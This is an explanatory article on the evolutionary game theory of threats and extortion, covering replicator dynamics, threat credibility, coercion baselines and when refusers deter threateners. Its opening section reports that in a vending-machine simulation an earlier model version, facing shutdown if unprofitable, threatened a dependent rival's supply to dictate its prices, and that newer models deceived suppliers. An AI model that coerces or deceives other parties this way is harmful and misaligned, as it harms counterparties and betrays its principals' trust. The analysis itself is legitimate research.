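# Can agents that never threaten survive among agents that do? Evolutionary models and evidence from AI agents

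## Threats, selection and evolutionary stability

Evolutionary game theory studies how the mix of behaviors in a population changes as the more successful ones spread. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to explain contests between animals, and researchers have since applied it to people, firms and computer programs. It can help answer whether agents that never threaten others can persist in a population where some do. A threat here is a commitment to harm another agent (the target) unless it does what the threatener demands, even though carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off.

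Suppose one program supplies another with stock, and would sell more if the buyer charged its customers less. The supplier can threaten to cut off the buyer's supply unless it lowers its price. The buyer never makes threats. If it gives in, it loses part of its margin. If it refuses and the supplier carries out the threat, both lose a worthwhile trade. Now suppose there are many programs of both kinds, and people copy the ones that earn most and delete the rest. Programs that never threaten forgo the income that others collect from threats, but this puts them at a disadvantage only as long as enough targets give in.

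The system card (a developer's report on the testing of a model) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 describes a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which AI models ran competing vending machines at one location. All the agents were told that only the most profitable would continue after a year and that the others would face shutdown. An earlier version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supply in order to dictate its prices. The rival models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did nothing of the kind. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a September report from Andon Labs, describes three newer models in the same simulation that did not collude with one another but all deceived their suppliers. The one threat in the earlier trial shows that such agents can arrive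 at the tactic, but predicting whether it would spread requires a model of threats and a model of selection.

### Why threats are hard to believe

The analysis of threats as moves in a game dates from the late 1950s, when nuclear deterrence gave the subject some urgency. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a lecture given in March 1959, describes a game with two stages. The threatener has already made a demand and announced how it will punish a refusal. The target first chooses whether to comply or resist. If the target resists, the threatener then chooses whether to punish it or accept the refusal.

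In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman calculates when a target should comply with a threat. Suppose the target loses 20 if it complies, nothing if it resists and goes unpunished, and 100 if it resists and the threatener punishes it. The expected loss from resisting is 100 times the probability of punishment, so the target does better to comply if it thinks that probability is above 20%. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. It equals the size of the demand divided by the size of the harm, so the greater the harm threatened, the less credible the threat needs to be. If the harm rises from 100 to 1,000, the threshold falls to 2%.

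A clear-headed target may not believe there is even a 2% chance that a threat will be carried out. Ellsberg's own example was a woman who, in December 1958, passed a note to a New York bank teller saying that the glass in front of her held acid and that she would throw it at him if he did not give her what she wanted. He handed over $3,420. The columnist Tim Harford argues in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013) that the teller could have reasoned that it was safe to refuse. Throwing the acid would have brought the woman nothing but a longer prison sentence, so her best move would have been to take the glass and try another bank. When the police arrested her at a second robbery, the glass contained tap water. A threat can influence the target only before the target decides, but the threatener has to carry it out afterwards, when doing so can no longer change the decision and still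 leaves the threatener worse off.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling made this difficulty part of the definition of a threat. A threatener says that it will do what it "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. A supplier that has found a better-paying customer and tells the old one to match the price or lose the stock is, in Schelling's terms, giving a warning, because it really does have an incentive to sell elsewhere. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, spells out the payoffs that a true threat requires. Surrender must be the best outcome for the threatener and must leave the target worse off than if there had been no threat. Carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than letting go, and also worse off than if it had never made the threat. The post adds that extortion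 and trade negotiation are hard to tell apart. This is true of the supplier's message, because its classification depends largely on what one takes to be normal business between the two.

These conditions do not require that carrying out the threat would hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling makes this point against other game theorists of the time with the example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. If the target believes the threat and would rather give way than collide, the threat succeeds and the new car is not damaged.

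The threatener therefore needs a way to make itself do what it will not want to do. Ellsberg lists four techniques: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, leave the target unsure what would be rational, or be or appear irrational. Schelling shows that a forfeit works only if it is large enough. In one of his examples, a player would lose 2 by keeping its word, and a forfeit of less than 2 changes nothing because the other player can see that the first would still lose less by breaking its word. Reputation can serve as the forfeit. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more effectively than a private citizen can, because the company will have to deal with later accidents and so must be seen to carry out such threats.

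Targets can make commitments too. A target that is visibly too obstinate to heed a threat, or that cannot receive the message, may deter the threatener from making one. But it must show its obstinacy before the threatener has committed itself. If the threatener is not persuaded and goes ahead, both lose. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes this as mutual prediction, in which a threatener that foresees refusal will not threaten, and a target that foresees punishment is more inclined to give in. The essay also warns that a demand for $10,000 may cost the target far more than that if paying encourages others to try.

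An agent built to carry out every threat does not need forfeits to make its threats credible, at least among agents that know how it works. But it must punish, at a loss to itself, each time it meets an agent built to refuse. How often that happens depends on the mix of agents in the population, so analyzing a single encounter is not enough.

### Payoff as growth

Evolutionary models take dispositions as given and show which of them become common. Each type in the population follows a fixed rule of behaviour. Members meet, usually in pairs and at random, and earn payoffs that determine how fast their type grows, so they don't need to reason. In biology, a payoff stands for expected future reproductive success, as Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams explain in *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998). Elsewhere, it can stand for the rate at which others imitate a type.

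The standard way to write this down is the replicator dynamics. If x is a type's share of the population, f the average payoff of its members and F the average payoff of the whole population, then

dx/dt = x (f − F).

In words, a type's share grows in proportion to both its current size and how far its payoff exceeds the average, and it shrinks if the payoff is below average. A type that makes up 10% of the population and earns 3 where the average is 2 gains share at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. At a share of 1%, the same advantage yields a rate of only 0.01. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, since the equation contains no mutation. Theorists therefore add a few members of a new type and check whether their share rises. If it does, the new type can invade.

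f is not constant, because a type's payoff depends on whom it meets, and that changes as the type spreads. A disposition that beats everyone it meets can therefore still do badly once it is common. Extortion strategies, for example, hold their user's surplus in a repeated game at a fixed multiple of the other player's. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that such a strategy, if it spreads, will face its own kind more and more often, and that two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero.

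### Evolutionary stability

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. To state this exactly, write u(s, t) for the payoff to an agent that uses strategy s against one that uses t. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative t, one of these conditions holds:

- u(s, s) > u(t, s); or
- u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t).

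While t is rare, almost every encounter is with an s-user, so each strategy's success depends mainly on how well it does against s. If s does better against s than t does, t's share of the population falls immediately. If the two do equally well against s, the rare encounters with t-users decide the outcome, and s resists t only if it does better against t than t does against itself.

Maynard Smith's Hawk-Dove game illustrates the definition. Two animals want the same prize, worth 2. A Hawk fights for it; a Dove only displays, and leaves if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, one gets the prize and the other gets an injury worth −4, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. When two Doves meet, each gets the prize half the time.

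| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a Dove | 0 | 1 |

A population of Doves is not stable, because a lone Hawk earns 2 where the Doves earn 1. A population of Hawks is not stable either, because a lone Dove earns 0 where the Hawks earn −1. If p is the share of Hawks, a Hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a Dove earns 1 − p. These are equal when p is one half. Hawks do better than Doves below that share and worse above it, so the population settles at half Hawks. In general, the share of Hawks settles at the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, as long as the cost is greater. A single strategy that fights half the time is evolutionarily stable here because it meets the tie-breaking condition. Hawks and Doves both earn 1/2 against it, the same as it earns against itself, but it does better against each of them than they do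 against their own kind. It earns −1/2 against a Hawk, where another Hawk would earn −1, and 3/2 against a Dove, where another Dove would earn 1.

The peaceful type therefore survives, but everyone earns 1/2, whereas everyone in a population of Doves would earn 1. This result does not necessarily apply to threats. Unlike a threatener, a Hawk makes no demand that the other side could accept, and its violence does not depend on the other side's answer. A Dove never attacks and always gives way, but an agent that never threatens may refuse to give way, and the Hawk-Dove game does not include that strategy.

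Some animals do seem to threaten. Adams and Roy Caldwell watched mantis shrimps defend their cavities in coral rubble by displaying a pair of claw-like appendages. Moulting shrimps, which could not fight, displayed more often than the others and often drove off much stronger intruders. In Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams's model of this behaviour, a display makes the resident more vulnerable if a stronger intruder attacks anyway. The evolutionarily stable strategy is for the weakest and strongest residents to threaten and for those in between to refrain. The weakest gain most from a display because they have no other way to keep an intruder out. Threatening and not threatening coexist in this model because every animal follows the same strategy, under which its strength determines whether it threatens. A moulting shrimp also avoids the usual dilemma of whether to carry out a threat that has failed,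 because it is unable to fight.

### Neutral drift and small populations

A strategy s can fail both conditions for evolutionary stability even though the newcomer t has no advantage. If u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) = u(t, t), the two types earn the same payoff whatever their shares of the population. Strategy s is then only neutrally stable against t, so selection neither spreads t nor removes it. Their shares change only by chance, which is called neutral drift.

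When nobody makes threats, agents that would give in to a threat earn the same as agents that would refuse, so the share of refusers can drift at random. If it falls low enough, threateners can invade a population that would have repelled them earlier.

The replicator equation leaves out chance because it describes a population so large that random events average out. In a finite population, chance alone can spread a newcomer's strategy to every agent. A single newcomer in a population of N agents that earns the same as the others will eventually replace them all with probability 1/N, because one current member's descendants will eventually make up the whole population, and each member is equally likely to be that one. This probability is 5% for twenty agents and negligible for a million.

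In a small population, an agent can also spread by harming others, because what matters is whether its payoff is higher than theirs. Suppose punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3. In a population of two, the punisher gains 2 relative to its only rival. In a population of N, punishment lowers the average payoff of the other N − 1 agents by 3/(N − 1), which exceeds the punisher's own loss only if N is less than 4. Carrying out a threat is therefore a disadvantage in a large population but can be an advantage in a very small one, where the credibility problem may disappear. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (2014) reports that extortion strategies also have better prospects when the population is very small.

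For AI agents, selection can mean that training strengthens the dispositions that score well, that people copy a successful agent, or that users and developers choose which agents to keep running. The vending-machine instructions said that such a choice would be made, and told each agent to maximize its profits relative to those of a handful of competitors.

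## Which agents count as non-threatening

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She tells him that she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. The example involves several dispositions that people often treat as one. Alice is willing to make threats, but she may or may not be willing to carry them out, since pressing the button after Bob refuses would cost her $500. Bob may or may not be the kind of person who pays. If he has a button of his own, he may or may not press it after losing his money, when it is too late to save it.

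An agent can make threats, carry them out, yield to them or retaliate against them, and it can do any of these without the others. Ellsberg's bank robber made a threat she could not carry out, because her glass held tap water. An agent that never makes threats may still carry out someone else's. For example, a program holding a deposit for two parties might destroy it on instructions from one of them. An agent that demands money from everyone it meets may pay as soon as someone demands money from it. Saying that an agent never threatens therefore does not specify whether it enforces threats, yields to them or retaliates.

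### Three kinds of non-threatening agent

A non-threatening agent in Bob's position can yield and send Alice the $1,000, or refuse and risk losing everything. Neither kind of agent would make such a demand of anyone else, but Alice gains $1,000 from one that yields and loses $500 if she carries out her threat against one that refuses.

A non-threatening retaliator hits back after an injury without having announced that it would. It may yield or refuse when someone threatens it, but unlike other agents that yield or refuse, it harms those that injure it.

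Announcing punishment and inflicting it are different acts, though in people they are linked. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) studies a game in which two players divide $20. The first player can share, keeping $7 and leaving $13 for the second, or grab, keeping $17 and leaving $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money accepts.

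Their model adds anger. A player's frustration is how far the best payoff it can still get falls below the payoff it expected. An angry player dislikes the other's earnings in proportion to this frustration and to its own sensitivity to anger, θ. If the second player expected $13 and can now get at most $3, its frustration is 10. Accepting would leave the other player with $17, so it is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to the second player. Punishing is worth 0, so the second player punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If it expected the grab, it feels no frustration and accepts. If it threatens beforehand to punish a grab and both players believe the threat, it comes to expect the $13 and really would punish. In the laboratory experiment, threats deterred grabbing but also increased costly punishment. A programmer, by contrast, could set an agent's willingness to threaten punishment separately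 from its willingness to carry it out.

Punishment without a stated threat can also have the same effect as a threat. *Implicit extortion* describes an agent that never makes a demand but harms its target whenever the target fails to do a certain thing. A target that learns from experience comes to associate the failure with the harm and starts to comply, perhaps without realizing that anyone is manipulating it. The extortioner may lose little by doing this, because it rarely has to inflict the harm once the target has learned.

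Silence is not enough to make an agent non-threatening, since this extortioner is silent too. To qualify, the retaliator must also respond only to injuries and not harm others for declining to give it something. But telling an injury from a refusal to help requires comparing the outcome with a baseline, and people disagree about which baseline to use.

### Leaving, rejecting and withholding

In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller imagines a group of friends choosing a film. One wants to see *La La Land*, the rest prefer *Moonlight*, and she says she might just go home, which nobody wants, including her. Her remark is a threat if the baseline is an evening at the cinema together, because going home would make everyone worse off. If the baseline is that each spends the evening alone, she is only declining to join them.

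The second baseline makes sense when both sides can return to what they had before they met. It makes less sense for the vending-machine business that had come to depend on a rival for its stock. A buyer that has dropped its other suppliers may be worse off after being cut off than if it had never dealt with the rival, so the rival can do as much damage by leaving as by attacking.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say 10, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing, so when it rejects an offer of 4, it loses 4 and the proposer loses 6. A responder who announces in advance that it will reject anything below 5 is making a threat if the baseline is a responder who accepts whatever it is offered, but only stating its terms if the baseline is no deal. A responder who rejects a poor offer without having announced anything has made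 no threat under either baseline.

Some participants in online discussions of decision theory take the equal split as the baseline and recommend that the responder sometimes accept less. For example, it accepts an offer of 4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer, who would keep 6, then expects slightly less than the 5 it could have had by offering half. This removes the incentive to make low offers, and fewer deals fail than if the responder always refused them. But the policy works only if the two players agree about what is fair. If each thinks itself entitled to 9, the proposer will offer 1, and the responder will accept less than one time in nine.

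A withheld reward raises the same difficulty. If Alice offers Bob $50 to paint her fence and he declines, he is no worse off than before. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day will sell it only if the addict also performs a disagreeable task. This is a threat compared with the usual sale, but it looks more like an offer when judged by what the supplier owes the addict. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* objects that Nozick uses the normal course of events as the standard in one case and what morality requires in another.

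The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was too unstable to use as a baseline. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed comparing the proposal with what would happen without the proposer's own contribution. By that measure, the drug supplier also seems to be making an offer, since there would be no dose without him.

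### The dispute over baselines

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue. But if the choice is too free, almost any refusal can count as a threat. The post *Are Markets Coercive?* discusses the legal scholar Robert Hale's argument that private property is coercive because the state helps owners exclude everyone else. The post objects that, by the same reasoning, someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it.

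We can't tell whether a demand is a threat from only the payoffs that remain once it has been made. After Alice's demand, Bob must choose between a certain loss of $1,000 and a risk of losing $10,000. A homeowner deciding whether to buy fire insurance may face the same figures, but the insurer did not create the risk of fire, whereas Alice created the risk that Bob faces. Some forum contributors conclude that "extortion" is just a name for demands we have decided to resist, and that the hard part is deciding which ones to resist.

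Others have proposed testing whether the target would be better off if everyone knew that it always refused. Bob would be better off, because Alice would have no reason to mention her button, so her demand is extortion. A shopkeeper known never to sell anything would be worse off, so a customer's request is trade. The baseline is what the other agent would have done if it had believed that its proposal could not succeed.

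This test suits evolutionary models, which already compare the payoffs of agents that refuse with those of agents that don't. People may not expect it to count a proposed 9-to-1 split in the ultimatum game as extortion, since both players gain from the deal. It does so because a responder known to reject anything below half gets 5, whereas one known to accept anything may get 1. Supporters of the test can reply that such a lopsided trade should be called extortion.

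The test is also hard to apply because nobody observes what the other agent would have done. In an example from a forum, a photographer sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has taken of them. He may be charging for a favor if they happened to be in the background of another shot, but he is extorting them if he waits near hotels to catch such couples. The case is harder if he works near hotels out of habit and photographers who work elsewhere go out of business. Competition will then have produced a trade that depends on extortion, although no photographer intended to extort anyone.

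Baselines matter most to accounts that define coercion by its effect on the target. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces the dominance of such accounts to a 1969 essay by Nozick, and contrasts them with accounts that focus on the coercer. When studying which dispositions spread, it is natural to start with the coercer and ask whether it would accept a loss to harm another agent if that agent could not respond to the prospect of harm. Alice, for example, would not spend $500 to ruin Bob for its own sake. This test still requires a baseline, namely a view of how the agent would otherwise behave. Whoever writes a formal model chooses that baseline when specifying the payoffs, but nobody has chosen one in a dispute between real traders.

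### Warnings, vows and tit-for-tat

Schelling separated warnings from threats by asking whether the speaker has an incentive to do what it announces. Schiller instead defines a warning as giving someone information about the game they are already playing, and a threat as changing the game. If I call out that the rope bridge you are stepping onto will break, I am warning you. If Wedge tells Biggs that she will punch him for taking the last slice of pizza, she is threatening him. If Luke, a bystander, tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, this is a warning, because Luke has no control over what Wedge does.

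Schiller admits that informing is hard to distinguish from threatening when speakers describe their own future conduct. In his sinister version of the bridge example, the speaker believes that he will push his friend off if she crosses, is surprised that she doesn't know this, and tells her. Schiller suggests that one relevant fact is that the speaker will still have to decide whether to push her once she steps onto the bridge.

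A program may have no such decision to make. If its code makes it punish every rival that undercuts its prices, a message saying so accurately describes the game as it already stands. It is better to treat the commitment as the threat, no matter when the agent or its programmer made it. If the message were classed as a warning instead, any agent could avoid being classed as threatening by committing itself early enough. Selection acts on the whole program, including its rule for punishing rivals.

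If Bob vows to ignore all threats, he is a refuser, even though his vow resembles a threat. The vow is conditional, it deprives Alice of the $1,000 she hoped for, and keeping it could lose Bob $10,000 to save $1,000. But it costs Alice nothing if she never threatens him, and if she does, she chooses whether to spend $500 on pressing the button. Bob would be making a threat if he vowed to destroy the property of anyone who threatened him, at some expense to himself, because this would leave Alice with less than she had at the start.

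Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. The strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Tit-for-tat harms a player who defects if the baseline is the payoff from mutual cooperation, but only withdraws a favor if the baseline is the payoff from mutual defection.

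Whether retaliating lowers tit-for-tat's payoff depends on the opponent. Against a player who always defects, it gets 1 per round by defecting and would get 0 by cooperating, so retaliating is better. Against another tit-for-tat player that has defected once by mistake, retaliating starts a cycle in which the two take turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 per round, whereas forgiving the mistake would have restored the 3 they were getting before. Tit-for-tat is best classed as a retaliator because it announces nothing and responds only to defections it has already suffered. However, an opponent who has worked out the rule has as much reason to cooperate as one who has heard it announced.

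### Threatening to pay someone

One might expect an agent to be harmless if it never punishes anybody and influences others only by paying them. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, show that payments can serve for extortion too. In one of their examples, two players have these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
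|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Row plays bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Row's best move is bottom and column's is right, whatever the other does, so each gets 10. An outsider now demands 2 from row and threatens to pay column 3 for playing left if row refuses. If row refuses, column gets 11 from left and only 10 from right, so it switches to left and row's payoff drops to 6. Row does better to pay the 2 and keep 8. The outsider could have demanded anything below 4, which is what row loses if column switches, and must offer column more than 2, which is what column would lose by switching without the payment.

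Ramírez and colleagues call this non-coercive because the outsider uses a reward, which column would welcome. But it is a threat to row, because the outsider will make row worse off unless row pays, even though doing so would leave the outsider 3 worse off with nothing left to gain. The model assumes that the outsider is bound to follow through. A rule against threats therefore has to refer to what happens to the target, because a rule against punishments would allow this scheme.

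The threatened payment can even go to the target. In a variant of the game, column gets 6 at top left and 4 at top right. The outsider demands a fee of 2 from row and threatens to pay row 3 for playing top if row refuses. After a refusal, the bonus makes top row's better move whatever column does. Column foresees this and plays left, so row gets 4 plus the bonus of 3, a total of 7. Row would have kept 8 by paying the fee. This assumes that row cannot turn the bonus down, and Ramírez and colleagues leave the right to refuse payments for later work.

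Ramírez and colleagues calculate that 56.25% of all two-player games with two moves each are vulnerable to the scheme in which the other player receives the payment, and about 16.7% are vulnerable to the scheme in which the target receives it. The vulnerable games are those in which some player gets its best possible outcome in equilibrium. Games without any conflict of interest are the most vulnerable, because either player has something to lose. On public blockchains, they add, automated agents could find such games and use self-executing contracts to make the commitment binding.

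### Deterrence and extortion

Alice's threat was extortionate because it was meant to get something from Bob that he already had. Deterrent threats, such as a threat to hit back if attacked, are meant to stop someone from inflicting an injury. An agent that gives up only extortionate threats loses the income they would have brought. If it gives up deterrent threats as well, it also loses a way to protect what it has.

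Dufwenberg and colleagues study a game that has an equilibrium, if players are sufficiently prone to anger, in which the second player gets $13 after sending a threat but would get only $3 after staying silent. A player who may not send threats can still punish a grab by the first player, but this costs the punisher the remaining $3 and comes too late to prevent the loss. Retaliating without a prior threat protects the player only once others have learned to expect it.

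The two sides of a conflict may not agree on which threats are deterrent. During the Cuban missile crisis, Americans considered it normal for Cuba to have no nuclear missiles and saw themselves as defending the status quo. The Soviet Union considered it normal for countries to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. An agent that is free to make deterrent threats and to choose its own baseline for what is normal can therefore justify a good deal of extortion.

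A strictly non-threatening agent uses threats for neither extortion nor deterrence. A population that gives up only extortion might withstand invaders that would overrun one that also gives up deterrence. Anyone who claims that non-threatening agents can survive must therefore specify which threats those agents have given up.

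## How many refusers it takes to make threats unprofitable

Whether an agent benefits from threatening depends on how its targets respond, and whether targets benefit from refusing depends on how many agents threaten. A small game can model both. Its numbers are illustrative, but the method works for any others.

Agents meet at random in pairs, and a coin toss decides which one can threaten. A threatener demands an amount d. If the target yields, it gives d to the threatener. If the target refuses, the threatener punishes it, and the target loses h while the threatener loses k. An agent that never threatens makes no demand, and both get 0. Suppose d = 2, h = 3 and k = 1.

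An agent either threatens or doesn't, and either yields or refuses, so there are four types. Agents can't tell each other's type in advance. Each row of the table gives one type's average payoff per meeting.

| | against a threatening yielder | against a threatening refuser | against a non-threatening yielder | against a non-threatening refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening yielder | 0 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
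| Threatening refuser | −0.5 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Non-threatening yielder | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-threatening refuser | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

When a threatening yielder meets a non-threatening refuser, half the time the threatening yielder makes a threat that fails and so loses 1, and half the time nothing happens, so it averages −0.5. When two threatening yielders meet, each is as likely to gain 2 as to lose 2, so both average 0.

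### The threshold for deterrence

Let r be the share of refusers in the population, including threateners that refuse when someone threatens them. A threatener that gets its chance meets a yielder with probability 1 − r and gains d. It meets a refuser with probability r and loses k. On average it earns

(1 − r)d − rk = d − r(d + k).

A non-threatening agent earns 0 from the same chance, so threatening pays only while

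r < d/(d + k).

With d = 2 and k = 1, threats become unprofitable once more than two thirds of the population refuses. A threat gains 0.5 on average if half the population refuses, and loses 0.4 if 80% refuses.

The threshold does not depend on h, the harm to the target. Alice demanded $1,000 from Bob and would have had to spend $500 to destroy his $10,000. She also needs at least a third of her targets to yield, although her threat is far more damaging in proportion to her demand. The harm affects threateners only indirectly, by affecting whether refusers survive.

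### Who pays for deterrence

Let m be the share of threateners. An agent faces a threat in a fraction m/2 of its meetings. A yielder loses d each time and a refuser loses h, so refusers earn m(h − d)/2 less per meeting than yielders. In the example this difference is m/2, or 0.05 if a tenth of the population threatens. As long as h is greater than d and there are some threateners, yielders earn more than refusers, however many agents refuse.

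Refusers deter threats for everybody, including yielders. In a population with 80% refusers, the share of threateners falls, and yielders benefit as much as refusers do, even though only the refusers took the punishment that caused the decline.

A public good benefits everyone, including those who didn't contribute to it. In *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2017) discusses public goods that fail without a minimum number of contributors. Someone whose contribution would bring the total up to the minimum gains by making it, but once there are plenty of contributors, people do better by free-riding. Refusal also has to reach a minimum, two thirds in this game, to make threats unprofitable. However, even the refuser that brings the total up to that minimum gains no advantage over the yielders around it, because they also benefit from the fall in threats, and selection acts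 only on differences in payoff.

Ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, raises the same problem in practice, because every payment helps make the next attack worthwhile. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, model companies that decide how much to invest in backups and whether to pay, and ask how far backups across whole industries would deter attackers. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) credits earlier research with showing that coordinated investment in backups can deter them. In the threat game, a backup reduces h. If it brings h below d, refusing is in the company's own interest and also deters attacks on others. But backups cost money even if no attack comes, so each company may still hope that the others will buy enough to deter attackers.

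### How attacks use up refusers

Refusers can defeat an invasion of threateners and still come out of it weaker. The replicator dynamics make it possible to calculate by how much. If threateners are no more and no less likely to refuse than other agents, the two shares change as follows:

dm/dt = m(1 − m)(2 − 3r)/2

dr/dt = −m r(1 − r)/2.

The share of threateners, m, falls when the share of refusers, r, is above two thirds and rises when r is below that. The share of refusers falls whenever there are any threateners. The ratio (1 − m)/(r²(1 − r)) stays constant, so the starting shares determine where the population ends up.

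Suppose 90% of the population refuses and threateners arrive until they make up 10% of it. Their threats are unprofitable and they die out, but by then the share of refusers has dropped to 88.5%. Four more invasions of the same size reduce it to 86.7%, 84.4%, 81.3% and 76.7%. In the sixth, the threateners shrink to about 3%, but before they disappear, the share of refusers falls below two thirds. Threatening then becomes profitable again, the threateners take over, and refusal dies out.

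As the share of refusers falls toward the threshold, the largest invasion the population can repel shrinks quickly. With 90% refusers, threateners would have to make up about 45% of the population to take over at once. With 80% refusers they would need about 14%, and with 70% they would need less than 1%. A population with 70% refusers therefore has hardly any protection, although a single threatener would lose money in it.

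### How refusal drifts away

Refusal can also disappear by neutral drift while nobody is threatening anyone. If each generation is a random sample of the one before and 90% of agents refuse, the share of refusers typically moves by about 3 percentage points per generation in a population of 100, and by about 0.3 points in a population of 10,000. Population size affects the speed of drift but not the chance that the share eventually falls to the two-thirds threshold. Because drift has no direction, the expected share stays at 90%. If q is the probability that the share reaches the threshold before it reaches 100%, then q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1 = 0.9, so q is 0.3. Even if the share reaches 100% first, drift can start again when a new yielder appears.

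Yielders that spread in this way make it profitable for threateners to enter. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) studies this kind of sequence, in which the spread of a neutral newcomer gives another type an advantage. The paper distinguishes neutrally stable strategies that can be invaded this way from those that cannot. Non-threatening refusal can be invaded this way.

### Which types are stable

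In a population of non-threatening refusers, refusers earn 0 against each other. A rare threatener of either kind earns −0.5 against them and dies out. A rare non-threatening yielder earns 0 against them, the same as they do. Evolutionary stability would then require refusers to earn more than yielders against a yielder, but both earn 0. Non-threatening refusal is therefore only neutrally stable.

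Threatening yielders also earn 0 against each other, but every rare alternative does worse against them:

- a threatening refuser earns −0.5, because it takes a punishment of 3 where the others pay 2;
- a non-threatening yielder earns −1, because it pays demands and makes none;
- a non-threatening refuser earns −1.5, because it takes the punishment and collects nothing.

So threatening and yielding is evolutionarily stable against the other three types. This holds whenever d is positive and h is greater than d, however large k is. If punishing cost the threatener 100, refusers would need to make up only about 2% of the population to deter threats. But refusers below that share would still earn less than yielders, so selection would eliminate them.

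A population of threatening yielders earns as much on average as a peaceful one, whereas the Hawks and Doves are all worse off because of their fighting. Nobody refuses, so nobody punishes, and each agent gains as a threatener what it loses as a target. The peaceful population would therefore have no advantage if whole populations competed with one another. It would have one if the target lost more by meeting a demand than the threatener gained, as might happen if a buyer had to shut down a profitable line of business to satisfy its supplier.

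### Threats that may not be carried out

Suppose threateners punish refusal with probability p, rather than always as in the model so far. A refuser then loses ph on average per threat, while a yielder still loses d, so refusing is better when p < d/h. This threshold, which is two thirds when d = 2 and h = 3, is Ellsberg's critical risk applied to a population.

Less reliable threateners lose less on average when refused, so it takes more refusers to deter them. The threshold becomes d/(d + pk), which is 80% if p is one half. But at that value of p, a refuser loses 1.5 on average from each threat and a yielder loses 2, so refusers do better than yielders whenever there are threateners. If the share of refusers has drifted down to 60%, threateners can invade, but their presence makes the share of refusers grow until it passes 80%, and then the threateners decline. Invasions by reliable threateners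 reduce the share of refusers instead.

The table leaves out bluffers, which threaten but don't punish, and so save k every time a target refuses. In a population of threatening yielders, a bluffer earns the same as everyone else because nobody ever refuses. Bluffers can therefore spread by drift, just as yielders can among non-threatening refusers. If bluffers come to make up more than a third of the threateners, p falls below two thirds and refusers can invade. Once there are refusers, bluffers also earn more than the threateners that punish. The evolutionary stability of threatening and yielding thus depends on the assumption that threateners always carry out their threats, which is what Ellsberg and Schelling thought needed explaining. That assumption may be reasonable for a program whose designer can fix its behaviour, as long as whoever copies or modifies the program keeps the part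 that punishes.

### Comparison with conditions for a single threat

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay that also uses the example of Alice and Bob, proposes three ratios for judging whether extortion will work. In the notation of the threat game, they are:

- d/k, what the threatener can gain relative to what it can lose;
- d/(h − d), what the target loses by giving in relative to the further loss that punishment would bring;
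- h/k, the harm to the target relative to the threatener's cost.

The essay's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if d/k and h/k are above 1 and d/(h − d) is below 1. Alice's threat meets all three conditions, with d/k = 2, h/k = 20 and d/(h − d) ≈ 0.11. The threat game has d/k = 2, h/k = 3 and d/(h − d) = 2, so it fails the last condition, which concerns the target's losses. A population of threatening yielders is still stable in that game.

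The disagreement comes from how likely the threatener is to carry out the threat. A target does better to yield if that probability, p, is above d/h. Since d/(h − d) is below 1 exactly when d/h is below one half, the essay's condition holds exactly when yielding is better even if p is only one half. In the threat game, p has to be above two-thirds, which is true of a threatener that always punishes. Similarly, d/k is above 1 exactly when threatening pays in a population where half the targets refuse.

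Any threat that meets these two conditions also meets the condition on h/k, because if d is greater than k and h is more than twice d, h must be more than twice k. The essay illustrates the condition on h/k by imagining that Alice's button destroys all her own money too. But she would then risk $10,000 to gain $1,000, so d/k is only 0.1, and one refuser in eleven would be enough to make her threat unprofitable. There is no need to compare her loss with Bob's, a point Schelling made with his two cars and Slantchev (2014) also makes in *National Security Strategy*.

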